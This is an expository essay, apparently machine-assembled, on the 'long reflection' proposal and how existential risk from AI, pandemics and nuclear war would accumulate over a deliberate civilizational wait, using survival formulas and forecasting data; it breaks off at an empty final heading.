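# Existential risk that accumulates while civilization postpones its largest decisions

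## What it means to postpone a civilization's largest decisions

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible acts and works out what is of value before committing to any one future. The philosopher William MacAskill named the idea in 2018, and Toby Ord, a fellow Oxford philosopher, gave it its best-known form in *The Precipice* (2020). A choice that could bind everyone who will ever live deserves a good deal of thought, but a civilization that still faces nuclear war, engineered pandemics or badly controlled AI runs some risk of ruin in every year it spends thinking. Whether it should wait depends on how that risk compares with what it would gain from the thinking, and on whether it could first make itself so safe that the risk no longer matters.

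### The decisions in question

Settling other star systems is the example that comes up most often. Settlers many light years away could not be called back, so the values and institutions they took with them might last as long as the settlements do. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that people able to leave Earth would have to decide how to govern a growing number of planets, and whether to aim for one unified future or let many different ones unfold. They might also want a constitution to keep the separate civilizations from destroying one another. MacAskill once suggested a very simple one that would divide the universe equally among the roughly ten billion people alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let them trade. The exchange appears in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), a collection of early statements of the idea. MacAskill expected the scheme to turn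 out pretty well but hesitated over it because, if there is a correct answer about what is valuable, many of the owners might miss it.

Humanity may also have to decide whether to redesign itself, through genetic engineering or by creating digital successors. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said that humanity might be like a caterpillar that ought to become a butterfly, but that it might also create successors whose existence has very little value. He counted such a catastrophic choice as a further existential risk.

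Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task, belongs on the list because the system or whoever controls it may end up settling all the other questions. MacAskill described one way this could happen in another podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. A society has obedient AI systems running its economy, notices how clever they are, and tells them to work out what is right and then do it. MacAskill is sympathetic to the view that there are moral facts for such a system to discover, but he called the instruction reckless because it would leave few options open. He would rather have AI systems supply the arguments while people make the judgements, or have people hand over that role gradually, maybe over a very long time.

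### Catastrophe, risk, lock-in and deferral

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which means permanently losing most of what its future could have been. By "potential" he means the value of the best futures that people could realistically bring about through their collective choices across all time. Extinction leaves only one possible future, with no people in it. In the talk where he first laid out the argument of his book, Ord added two catastrophes that leave survivors: a "world in ruins", where civilization has collapsed and can never re-establish itself, and a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime rules everywhere and can keep itself in power indefinitely. Billions of people might be alive in the second of these worlds. For a civilization to survive a long wait, it therefore has to avoid all of these outcomes, not only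 extinction.

Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period. The period matters because one percent per year is a much greater risk than one percent per century. Ord puts the risk over the coming century at roughly one in six. He uses the fossil record to estimate that all natural risk is at most about one in 10,000 per century. He judges the risk from existing human-made dangers to be about 30 times larger than that, and the risk from emerging technologies to be about 50 times larger than the risk from existing human-made dangers. Emerging technologies therefore account for nearly all of his estimate, and his figure for them depends on his beliefs about engineered pandemics, AI and unforeseen dangers. He does not expect every reader to arrive at the same number.

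Lock-in is a state of the world, such as a set of values or a regime, that has become practically impossible to change. In *The Precipice*, Ord classifies existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form. MacAskill devotes a long chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to the lock-in of bad values and suggests that it is as dangerous as extinction. A reviewer of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor found many historical cases of lock-in that did harm for decades, but thought that permanent lock-in would depend on AI having novel properties, which the book describes too vaguely. The doubt is reasonable given the historical record, because no past regime had officials who never aged or settlements that nobody could reach. An argument that lock-in could be permanent has to rely on technologies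 that would make such things possible. Lock-in can also be good, and a ban on some weapon of extinction might be worth making permanent. The worry behind the long reflection is that people cannot yet tell good lock-ins from bad ones.

Deferral means deliberately putting off a choice that one could make now. Laboratories that knew how to build superintelligence but held back would be deferring it. Humanity is not currently deferring the settlement of the galaxy, because it cannot settle the galaxy. During a deferral, people could still make small or reversible choices, as well as large ones they were already confident about.

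### Ord's three phases

Ord makes deferral part of what he calls a grand strategy for humanity, which has three phases. The first is to reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. How low it must be is a separate question, since even a small risk adds up over a long enough future. Reaching existential security requires direct work on current threats, as well as norms and institutions that will keep containing new ones long after their founders die. The second phase is the long reflection. In the third, humanity achieves its potential by bringing about whichever future the reflection favoured.

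Ord thinks people today should put most of their effort into getting through the period of danger, because safety cannot wait. Starting to reflect now would do no harm, but it is less urgent. He argues that once people have got through the danger, their descendants will have as much time to reflect as they need.

Ord only sketches what those descendants would do with the time. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post that transcribes the relevant pages of his book, lists the possible aims from most to least ambitious. The best result would be the true answer to which future is best, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, people would look for the answer on which an ideal process of reflection would converge. If there were no such convergence, they would seek the best conciliation among the remaining views. Moral philosophy would be central, but people would also need science,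 engineering, economics and political theory to establish which futures are feasible and how to reach them. Ord imagines a public conversation, open to anyone who wants to join, while many people get on with other projects. The blogger wonders who the "we" in this plan would turn out to be. Even in a civilization that faced no danger, if mainly reflective people joined, they might conclude that those who disagree have simply failed to reflect, and lose sympathy with them.

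### How long the wait would be

MacAskill first publicly described the long reflection in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). He imagined a world with existential risk "reduced to basically zero" and far more advanced technology than today's, in which perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable and put off moving to the stars. Eight months later he spoke of a million years. Hilary Greaves and colleagues included the idea in the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that closed in July 2025. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, listed a long reflection among the scenarios in which humanity might still get its philosophy right. In this scenario, everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives and before humanity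 colonizes space. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Long reflection* lists the proposed lengths together.

| Proposer | Length | What waits in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, January 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands | Moving to the stars; building civilization in one particular way |
| MacAskill, September 2018 | Perhaps a million years | Any final answer about where society should be heading |
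| Greaves and colleagues, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Irreversible decisions such as spreading to the stars |
| Dai, 2019 | Thousands or millions of years | Further technological progress and space colonization |
| Ord, 2020 | Centuries, or more | Major irreversible changes to humanity's future |

These estimates are guesses, as Ord says of his own. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI-assisted thinkers might get through more in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand, which would make the low end of the range far lower. The essay also reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal.

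MacAskill defended his figures by comparing them to the share of a life someone should spend thinking before choosing a career, which his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested was at least a tenth of one percent. A million years is the same share of a billion years. Ord has a second reason not to worry about waiting. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of humanity's reach, but the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion of what is reachable, according to *The Precipice*. At that rate, waiting 10,000 years would lose about two millionths of the total, and waiting a million years would lose about a fiftieth of one percent.

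The calculation that makes delay look nearly harmless counts only time and galaxies, and assumes that a civilization will still exist after the wait to use them. Ord and MacAskill can assume this because they put security first. Without security, delay could lose far more. A century of delay loses one part in fifty million of the reachable galaxies, whereas Ord estimates a one in six chance of losing the entire future this century. Not all of that risk comes from waiting, since some of it comes from things people may do rather than from the passing of time. But even a thousandth of it would outweigh the lost galaxies several thousand times over.

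### The case for waiting, and the objection

People who thought hard about ethics have been badly wrong before, and some decisions can't be reversed. Aristotle defended slavery, and Kant, according to MacAskill's interview with 80,000 Hours, ranked the races by moral worth and thought it permissible to kill illegitimate children. MacAskill infers that people now living probably hold equally bad convictions without knowing it. Later generations could correct the old errors because laws and customs were still open to change. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that if humanity had reached the stars a few hundred years ago, it might have taken slavery along, and a civilization that left today might take factory farming. An honest mistake in moral theory could do as much damage as cruelty. Suppose that settlers fill the universe with enormous numbers of barely happy minds. This would be very good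 if total well-being is what matters, but terrible if lives below some threshold of well-being make the world worse. The case for waiting doesn't depend on objective moral truth, only on the belief that careful thought tends to improve decisions. A civilization that waits can also still do later almost anything it could have done at once.

That last sentence is true only if the civilization survives to act on what it learns. A reader commenting on the same essay objected that it would also be a catastrophe if everyone died during the reflection, and that this possibility should limit how long anyone is willing to reflect. The full objection has three premises and a conclusion.

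1. The civilization is not yet safe. Ord and MacAskill would deny this of the period they have in mind, since on their plan reflection begins only after security. The premise therefore turns on whether humanity can secure its safety first, and whether it can do so without taking the very decisions it meant to postpone, which Felix Stocker and Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, both doubt. It turns as well on whether several rival powers with advanced AI could be safe from one another.

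2. An unsafe civilization bears some risk of existential catastrophe every year. How such a risk adds up over a long wait is a matter of arithmetic. It takes argument to say which dangers grow with time spent waiting and which come only with acting. There is also the question of what happens to the yearly figure if technology stops at a dangerous level, or if population, institutions and judgement decline along the way.

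3. Waiting adds years. How many it adds depends on whether faster deliberation could shorten the wait, and on whether a civilization could divide it, taking some decisions early and holding others back. Whether it adds any at all depends on whether competing states and companies, each able to act alone, would keep an agreement to hold off.

4. So waiting has a price in survival, and whoever recommends it must set that price against what deliberation gains. This leaves open which is larger. A hasty choice can be an existential catastrophe in its own right if it locks in bad values, and the price may be worth paying for a long time. The test is to find the point at which further deliberation costs more than it gains. Superintelligence is the hardest case, because the technology a civilization would be postponing might end some of the dangers it faces while it waits.

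## How a yearly risk adds up over a long wait

Calculating how much a wait lowers the chance of survival requires a risk for each year and a way to combine the years. The hazard rate, h(t), is the probability of existential catastrophe per year at a time t years from now, given survival until then. It can rise or fall as weapons, safeguards and politics change.

Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over a period. With a steady rate of 0.2 percent a year, it comes to 0.2 after a century and 2 after 1,000 years. Because it can exceed 1, it is not a probability. When the rate changes over time, cumulative risk is the integral of h(t), the area under its curve.

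Survival probability is the chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe. A civilization has to survive the first year, then the second, and so on, so the yearly chances multiply. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.998 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 13.5 percent. With ever shorter steps in place of years, the product becomes an exponential:

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

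Here T is the length of the wait, the integral is the cumulative risk, and exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. A cumulative risk of 0.01 leaves a 99 percent chance of survival, a cumulative risk of 1 leaves 37 percent, and 3 leaves 5 percent. The chance of survival depends only on the cumulative risk, so a dangerous decade at the start of a wait lowers that chance as much as an equally dangerous decade at the end.

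### If today's risk persisted

Ord's estimate of a one in six risk per century leaves a five in six chance of survival, which implies a hazard rate h of about 0.18 percent a year (from exp(−100h) = 5/6). If that rate never changed, civilization would have a 16 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a one in 80 million chance of lasting 10,000 years, the length MacAskill first proposed for the long reflection. The chance of survival would fall below 50 percent after about 380 years, before even the "centuries" that Ord has in mind were over.

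Ord, who puts security before reflection, does not expect this century's rate to persist, and not all of the risk comes from the passing of time. But a long wait would require a much lower rate. For a nine in ten chance of getting through 10,000 years, the average rate must be no higher than about one in 95,000 a year, roughly 170 times lower than Ord's figure for this century. For the same chance over a million years, it would have to be a hundred times lower still.

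### Constant and falling rates

If the yearly risk stays constant and above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain. The sum of the yearly risks grows in proportion to time, without limit, so the probability of survival shrinks towards zero. Cutting the yearly risk to a tenth only delays catastrophe, raising the expected survival time from about 550 years to 5,500 in Ord's case.

A civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if its yearly risk falls fast enough for the total over all future years to be finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic study of whether faster technological progress makes civilization safer, states this as an exact condition. Falling towards zero isn't enough on its own, because the yearly risk can do that forever and still add up to an infinite total.

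Suppose the rate starts at Ord's 0.18 percent a year. In a slow decline, h(t) = 0.0018/(1 + t/100), the rate falls to half its starting value after one century and a tenth after nine, and in the long run it is roughly proportional to 1/t. In a fast decline, h(t) = 0.0018/(1 + t/100)², it falls to a quarter after one century and a hundredth after nine, and in the long run it is roughly proportional to 1/t².

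| Path of the rate | Survival over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years | Over a million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 16% | 1 in 80 million | Practically zero | Zero |
| Falling like 1/t | 65% | 43% | 19% | Zero |
| Falling like 1/t² | 85% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

In the slow decline, each doubling of the elapsed time adds roughly the same amount to the total, so the total grows without limit. In the fast decline, each doubling adds about half as much as the one before, and the total for all future time is 0.18, the same as for a single century at today's rate.

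Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger from technology grows like (1 + t)ᵏ while safeguards divide it by (1 + t)². The total risk over all time is finite if k is less than 1 and infinite if k is greater than 1. If k is between 1 and 2, the world becomes safer every year, but catastrophe is still certain eventually. People in such a world might see the risk fall for many centuries and be unable to tell that it was falling too slowly.

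A wait of fixed length is less demanding because the total risk only has to stay small until the wait ends. The slow decline in yearly risk would be good enough for a reflection lasting a few centuries, but a poor basis for one lasting 10,000 years.

### Not knowing the rate

So far the rate has been a known number. Suppose instead that the evidence makes 0.2 percent a year and 0.001 percent a year equally likely. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 13.5 percent at the higher rate and 99 percent at the lower one, so the overall chance is the average of the two, about 56 percent. Someone who averaged the rates first and put the result, about 0.1 percent, into the formula would wrongly get 37 percent.

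Averaging the rates overstates the danger, and more so the longer the wait, because the chance of survival does not fall in a straight line as the rate rises. Once the rate is high enough to make survival unlikely, raising it further can lower that chance only a little. Over a century, averaging the rates understates the chance of survival by about half a percentage point. Over 10,000 years, the correct chance is 45 percent, while the average rate gives about one in 23,000.

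Survival is also evidence about the yearly risk. A civilization that began with even odds between two possible rates and lasted 1,000 years should be about 88 percent confident that it faces the lower one. The risk it expects in the following year has dropped from 0.1 percent to about 0.025 percent, even though the actual risk hasn't changed.

This is limited comfort to anyone planning a long reflection, because most of the 56 percent comes from the possibility that the world was safe all along. If the higher rate is the true one, a 1,000-year wait has about a six in seven chance of ending in catastrophe. Uncertainty helps only if there is a real chance that the rate is very low. If the lowest possible rate were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years could not exceed one in 22,000, however uncertain people were about whether the true rate was higher. It would make sense to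 find out more about the rate before committing to a wait of that length.

### What the fossil record implies

The best evidence concerns natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the survival formula to estimate how high the yearly risk could have been, given how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so they treat any higher rate as practically excluded. At a yearly risk of one in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. For the whole genus *Homo*, about two million years old, the same one in ten threshold gives an upper bound of one in 870,000 a year.

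People usually quote the last figure, but it is less firm than it sounds. It rules out only yearly risks that would have given the genus less than a one in ten chance of surviving this long, and outcomes with a one in ten chance are not rare. The stricter one-in-a-million test, applied to the genus, gives a weaker limit of one in 140,000 a year.

Survivorship could bias estimates based on this record, because anyone able to study it must descend from survivors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that early humans had to pass a further step, such as acquiring language or science, before they could examine their own past. If the extinction rate had been high, the few who reached that step would mostly have done so early, and would see a short record. A long record is therefore still evidence against a high rate. In the simplest version of the model, the correction never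 changes the bounds by more than a factor of about two. The argument fails if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years, but the researchers find such timing implausible.

Even with no human-made risk, a constant yearly extinction risk of one in 870,000 would leave only about a 32 percent chance of surviving a million years. The true natural rate may be much lower than this bound, and an advanced civilization could presumably deflect asteroids. But the bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or lessened since prehistory. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), cites a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bound does not account for how natural disasters might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization.

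### Estimates of the human-made risk

Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years and advanced AI for far less, so the record of surviving them is too short to put a useful upper limit on the risk they pose. Estimates of human-made risk rest mainly on judgement. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in ten from AI that does not share human aims, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. He means these figures to convey the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it fair to regard them as partly guesswork, and note that the philosopher David Thorstad considers the pandemic figure too high. They also cite a 2008 survey in which specialists in global catastrophes put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19 percent.

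The most careful attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular dangers, experts on existential risk in general, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. They made forecasts and refined them over four stages, exchanging written arguments in teams. The organizers paid for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay for it, they also rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's forecasts. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000.

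The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20 and 9 percent. The two groups differed most over AI. AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent.

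In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs because no result was likely to embarrass them soon. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones.

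More recent figures fall in the same range. The updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with about three percentage points from AI.

The next table converts each estimate into the constant yearly rate that would produce it, and then extends that rate over a long wait.

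| Estimate | Yearly rate | Survival over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey: 19% by 2100 | 0.23% | 10% | 1 in 9 billion |
| Ord: one in six in a century | 0.18% | 16% | 1 in 80 million |
| Tournament experts: 6% by 2100 | 0.08% | 45% | 1 in 2,800 |
| Metaculus, March 2026: 5% by 2100 | 0.07% | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Superforecasters: 1% by 2100 | 0.013% | 88% | 28% |
| Natural extinction, upper bound | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 99% |

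Ord's row covers every kind of existential catastrophe, whereas the others cover only extinction or something close to it, so they leave out outcomes such as permanent tyranny and probably overstate the chance that a long reflection would succeed. A long wait also magnifies disagreements about risk. Experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of six on the risk this century, but by a factor of more than 700 on the chance of surviving 10,000 years. Even the superforecasters' rate, if it lasted, would make a reflection of that length more likely to fail than to finish.

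### How the estimates could be wrong

The answer depends a good deal on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question, gave an average of about 50 percent, probably in large part because worried people chose to come. The tournament had a milder version of this problem, since about 42 percent of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a prominent cause, compared with 9 percent of its superforecasters.

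A question's wording can affect estimates even more. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. When it gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X", the median was one in 15 million. Wording may affect experts' estimates less than the public's, but nobody has shown by how much. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that researchers do not yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

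Accuracy on nearer questions has so far not helped to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions with known answers by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy had no clear relation to beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to its doing so by then. Forecasts of AI risk from 2022 therefore rest on underestimates of AI progress. After the tournament, superforecasters who were told to assume human-level AI by 2070 raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from about 0.2 percent to 1 percent.

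The conversion to a constant rate may be the weakest step. Karger's institute later brought together about 11 people on each side of the argument over AI. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. At constant rates, those figures would grow over 1,000 years to about 98 percent and just over 1 percent. But when the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and included some disasters short of extinction, the worried group said 40 percent and the sceptics said 30 percent. The worried group evidently expects most of the danger to come early and then pass, while the sceptics expect it later. Their disagreement about this century therefore matters much less than it seems to for a civilization planning to wait 1,000 years.

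## State risks and transition risks

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) distinguishes state risks from transition risks, which Bostrom calls step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, and its total depends directly on how long the condition lasts, so a constant yearly rate represents it well. A soldier who keeps his head above the parapet runs this risk from an enemy sniper. A transition risk comes from moving to a new condition and vanishes once the move is complete. Bostrom's example is a minefield, where running across twice as fast does not halve the danger. Someone who expects most of the danger from AI to come early and then pass has a transition risk in mind, which a constant yearly rate cannot represent.

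Bostrom used the distinction to consider which way to pull an imaginary lever that would speed up or slow down technological and political change while daily life went on at its usual rate. State risks are a reason to speed up, provided there is a realistic prospect of reaching a much safer condition. Transition risks are a reason to prepare well for the transition, which may mean slowing down. He thought that if technology froze at its 2014 level, an existential catastrophe within ten years would be very unlikely. A decade's delay would therefore add little risk, but he did not say the same of a 10,000-year delay.

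The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with the distinction but identifies a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead as a precursor. Ord discusses the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. In an interview with Ord about the book, Fitch said that people should deal with state risks as fast as they can but manage a transition at a pace they can sustain.

### A test for telling them apart

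Bostrom's definition suggests a test for distinguishing the two kinds of risk. Suppose the time spent in a condition doubled and nothing else changed. The cumulative risk would roughly double if it is a state risk and stay about the same if it is a transition risk.

If nobody tries to deflect asteroids, the cumulative risk of an impact over 200 years is twice the risk over 100. The risk from nuclear arsenals also accumulates, because each year that countries keep them brings another chance of a false alarm or a crisis that escalates. Bostrom classes this as a human-made state risk and attributes it to an international system with no authority above national governments.

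Engineered pandemics are mostly a state risk once people know how to make the pathogens, because a laboratory accident or an attack could happen in any year. However, the yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, an update of his views, observes that people with fewer skills and simpler laboratories can soon repeat the latest techniques, and that AI language models speed this up. Very few people want to cause a catastrophe, but the more people are able to, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. He also sees promise in genetic sequencing that could detect an unknown pathogen early, and in filters and ultraviolet light that clean indoor air. The test holds all of these factors fixed, but they would change during an actual century of waiting.

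The arrival of the first superintelligence is the standard example of a transition. Bostrom suggests that if AI rose very quickly from human level to far beyond it, the risk might depend on what people had done beforehand and hardly at all on whether the rise took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) describes a cumulative risk that climbs slowly while asteroids and nuclear war are the only threats, jumps when superintelligence arrives, and then probably levels off, because by then either the catastrophe has happened or a well-aligned system can prevent others. The levelling off is more doubtful than the rest, because it assumes that whoever controls such a system can and will use it to prevent other catastrophes.

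Launching the first self-replicating space probes, which would build copies of themselves from material they found at their destinations, would also be a transition risk. Like settlers of distant stars, the probes might soon be impossible to recall. Waiting twice as long would not make the launch itself more dangerous. But if a hundred groups could each launch a probe, every further year would give each group another chance to lose patience and launch.

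### Cases that are both

Nuclear weapons have posed both kinds of risk. Physicists in the wartime American bomb project worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that it would not. This was a transition risk, since the danger would have passed within moments of the first test in 1945. Nuclear war is a state risk, which began with the invention of the bomb and has lasted ever since.

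A state risk can also change over time. Ord thinks nuclear risk has gone up since he wrote his book, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the likelihood of a new arms race and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. He had not rated the risk higher partly because scientists knew of no way for an all-out war with the arsenals of the time to cause human extinction. Much larger arsenals would weaken that reason. Complete disarmament would end this state risk, but the transition would carry its own risk, because a government that had secretly kept a few weapons could threaten all the others.

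A transition that rivals have agreed to postpone can become a dangerous state. Suppose several powers could each build superintelligence, with a 2 percent chance each year that one of them breaks the agreement and rushes ahead, and a 30 percent chance that a rushed attempt ends in catastrophe. All the danger lies in the transition, but waiting at first adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk a year, more than three times the yearly rate that Ord's estimate implies for all dangers together. After 35 years, there is about a 50 percent chance that one of the powers has rushed ahead and a 15 percent chance that a catastrophe has followed.

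These invented figures leave out the danger that suspicion alone leads to war. The total in this example still can never exceed 30 percent, because the rush happens only once, whereas an ordinary state risk that never falls eventually makes catastrophe certain. The likelihood of a rush depends on politics. Ord notes that the race towards advanced AI was for some years between a few laboratories, and that in 2023 it became a race between the world's largest companies.

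Some transitions may also have to happen more than once. Bostrom gives the example of a civilization that first creates machine intelligence by copying human brains into software. Even if it did this safely, it would still face a second transition, to AI more powerful than any copied brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, forcing a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about, for instance, new weapons of mass destruction or races to seize resources in space.

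If ten such steps each carry a 1 percent risk, the total risk is 9.6 percent whether they take a decade or a millennium, unless haste makes the individual steps more dangerous. But a civilization that took a 1 percent risk every 50 years, for as long as it lasted, would bear an average risk of 0.02 percent a year. For planning a long wait, this is a state risk, and the dangerous state is continuing to take such steps.

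### Risk per century or risk per transition

Researchers usually estimate existential risk per century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people who calculate the value of reducing risk should use the risk in each period, not the cumulative risk over the whole future. Even a small chance of surviving for a very long time requires very low risk in each century. Humanity would need to keep the risk to about two in a million per century to have a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years.

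In an online discussion of Thorstad's paper, one commenter argued that a century is an unnatural unit for much of the risk that people create. He compared humanity to someone on a boat. The chance of slipping overboard at a random moment grows with time on board, but the chance of falling in while raising the sail does not, and the sail has to be raised only once. Suppose raising it carries a 50 percent risk, nothing else is dangerous, and one century has passed without an attempt. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate chances from a short record, then gives a one in three chance of an attempt in the next century. If none occurs, the chance falls to one in four for the following century, then one in five, and so on.

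The risk for the next century is therefore about 17 percent, which happens to match Ord's figure for all dangers together. Seen from today, the risk in the century beginning 10,000 years from now is about 0.01 percent. The risks of all future centuries add up to 50 percent, so the sailor has an even chance of staying aboard forever. A constant risk of 17 percent per century would instead make disaster certain eventually. The risk per century falls gradually only because nobody knows when the attempt will come.

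Another commenter objected that the picture of the sail assumes, without argument, that the danger of a transition will pass. Nuclear weapons arrived through a transition, and afterwards the danger stayed, rising and falling with world politics. Other technologies might do the same, leaving humanity with a risk that settles at perhaps 1 percent instead of dropping to almost nothing. Societies are always changing from one condition to another, so calling a change a "transition" does not show that its danger will pass.

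The first commenter accepted that nuclear risk is a state risk but thought that most AI risk is not. In his view, either some attainable way of organizing society makes the risk very low, or a very long future is unlikely whatever unit one uses. If such a way exists, the important question is whether humanity survives long enough to reach it. He also agreed that a gradual fall in state risk would support the same conclusion, so the two disagreed less about units than about what happens after the dangerous step.

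The objection is sound as far as it goes, because a risk per transition says nothing about the risk that follows. A civilization deciding how long to wait still needs both measures, since extra time affects them differently. The survival formula for a wait of length T can keep them apart:

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ hₛ(t) dt) × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Here hₛ is the hazard rate from state risks alone, and each p is the chance that a transition made during the wait ends in catastrophe, given survival up to that point. Postponing a transition until after the wait removes its p from this formula, but the risk then falls in the years that follow.

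### Taking Ord's estimate apart

Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century includes both state risks and transition risks. If the dangers are independent, their cumulative risks add up, and AI, at one in ten, makes up about 58 percent of the total. Engineered pandemics, at one in 30, make up 19 percent, and nuclear war, at one in 1,000, about half of one percent. The remaining 23 percent, a chance of roughly one in 24, covers everything else, including climate change and unforeseen dangers. This remainder is approximate because Ord rounds his figures.

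Dividing the five in six chance of surviving the century by the nine in ten chance of surviving AI gives a 92.6 percent chance of surviving everything else, or a risk of 7.4 percent per century. Without AI, the yearly risk falls from 0.18 percent to about 0.077 percent. The table shows this result and two further reductions.

| Dangers treated as state risks | Yearly rate | Survival over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
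|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.18% | 16% | 1 in 80 million |
| All except AI | 0.077% | 46% | 1 in 2,200 |
| Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and natural dangers | 0.035% | 70% | 3% |
| Nuclear war and natural dangers | 0.0011% | 99% | 90% |

Using Ord's total as a yearly rate therefore more than doubles the apparent yearly risk of waiting. The AI risk still counts after this correction. A civilization that built superintelligence once during the 1,000 years, at a risk of one in ten, would have a 42 percent chance of surviving the period, compared with 46 percent if it never built it.

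The calculation assumes that the whole AI entry is a transition risk and that the other dangers would stay the same if AI were postponed, but neither assumption is quite true. AI well short of superintelligence can already help people make pathogens, and a race to build stronger AI can add to the danger of war. Ord told Fitch that perhaps a tenth of all existential risk this century would go away if people could rule out war between great powers. War contributes to several of his entries, so the dangers are not fully independent.

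Ord's one in ten is the risk per century, which differs from the risk per transition because it includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence within the century. If that were as likely as not, the risk of the transition itself would be one in five. As McAleese points out, the figure also allows for the effort that people will probably put into making AI safe, so it would be too low for a transition that took everyone by surprise. The table also still applies this century's rates to later ones.

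If AI is set aside, the chances of surviving a long wait depend mostly on engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks. If both were temporary, a civilization would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, even with nuclear risk continuing at Ord's rate. If pandemic risk alone stayed at today's level permanently, the chance would be 3 percent. According to the EA Forum's entry, most existential risk must come from transitions, because people create nearly all of it and human-made risks tend to be transition risks, while natural ones tend to be state risks. That conclusion may well be right on Ord's figures, but AI accounts for only 58 percent of the total risk. Most of the rest is also human-made, and much of that could persist as state risk.

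The largest risk estimates are also the least certain. In a forum post, bgarfinkel remarked that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse, and cited Ord's ranking as an example. Someone who has just heard of such a risk might reasonably put the chance of disaster at around 10 percent. Better understanding could change that estimate a lot, whereas nobody expects the estimate for asteroids to change much.

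### What waiting adds

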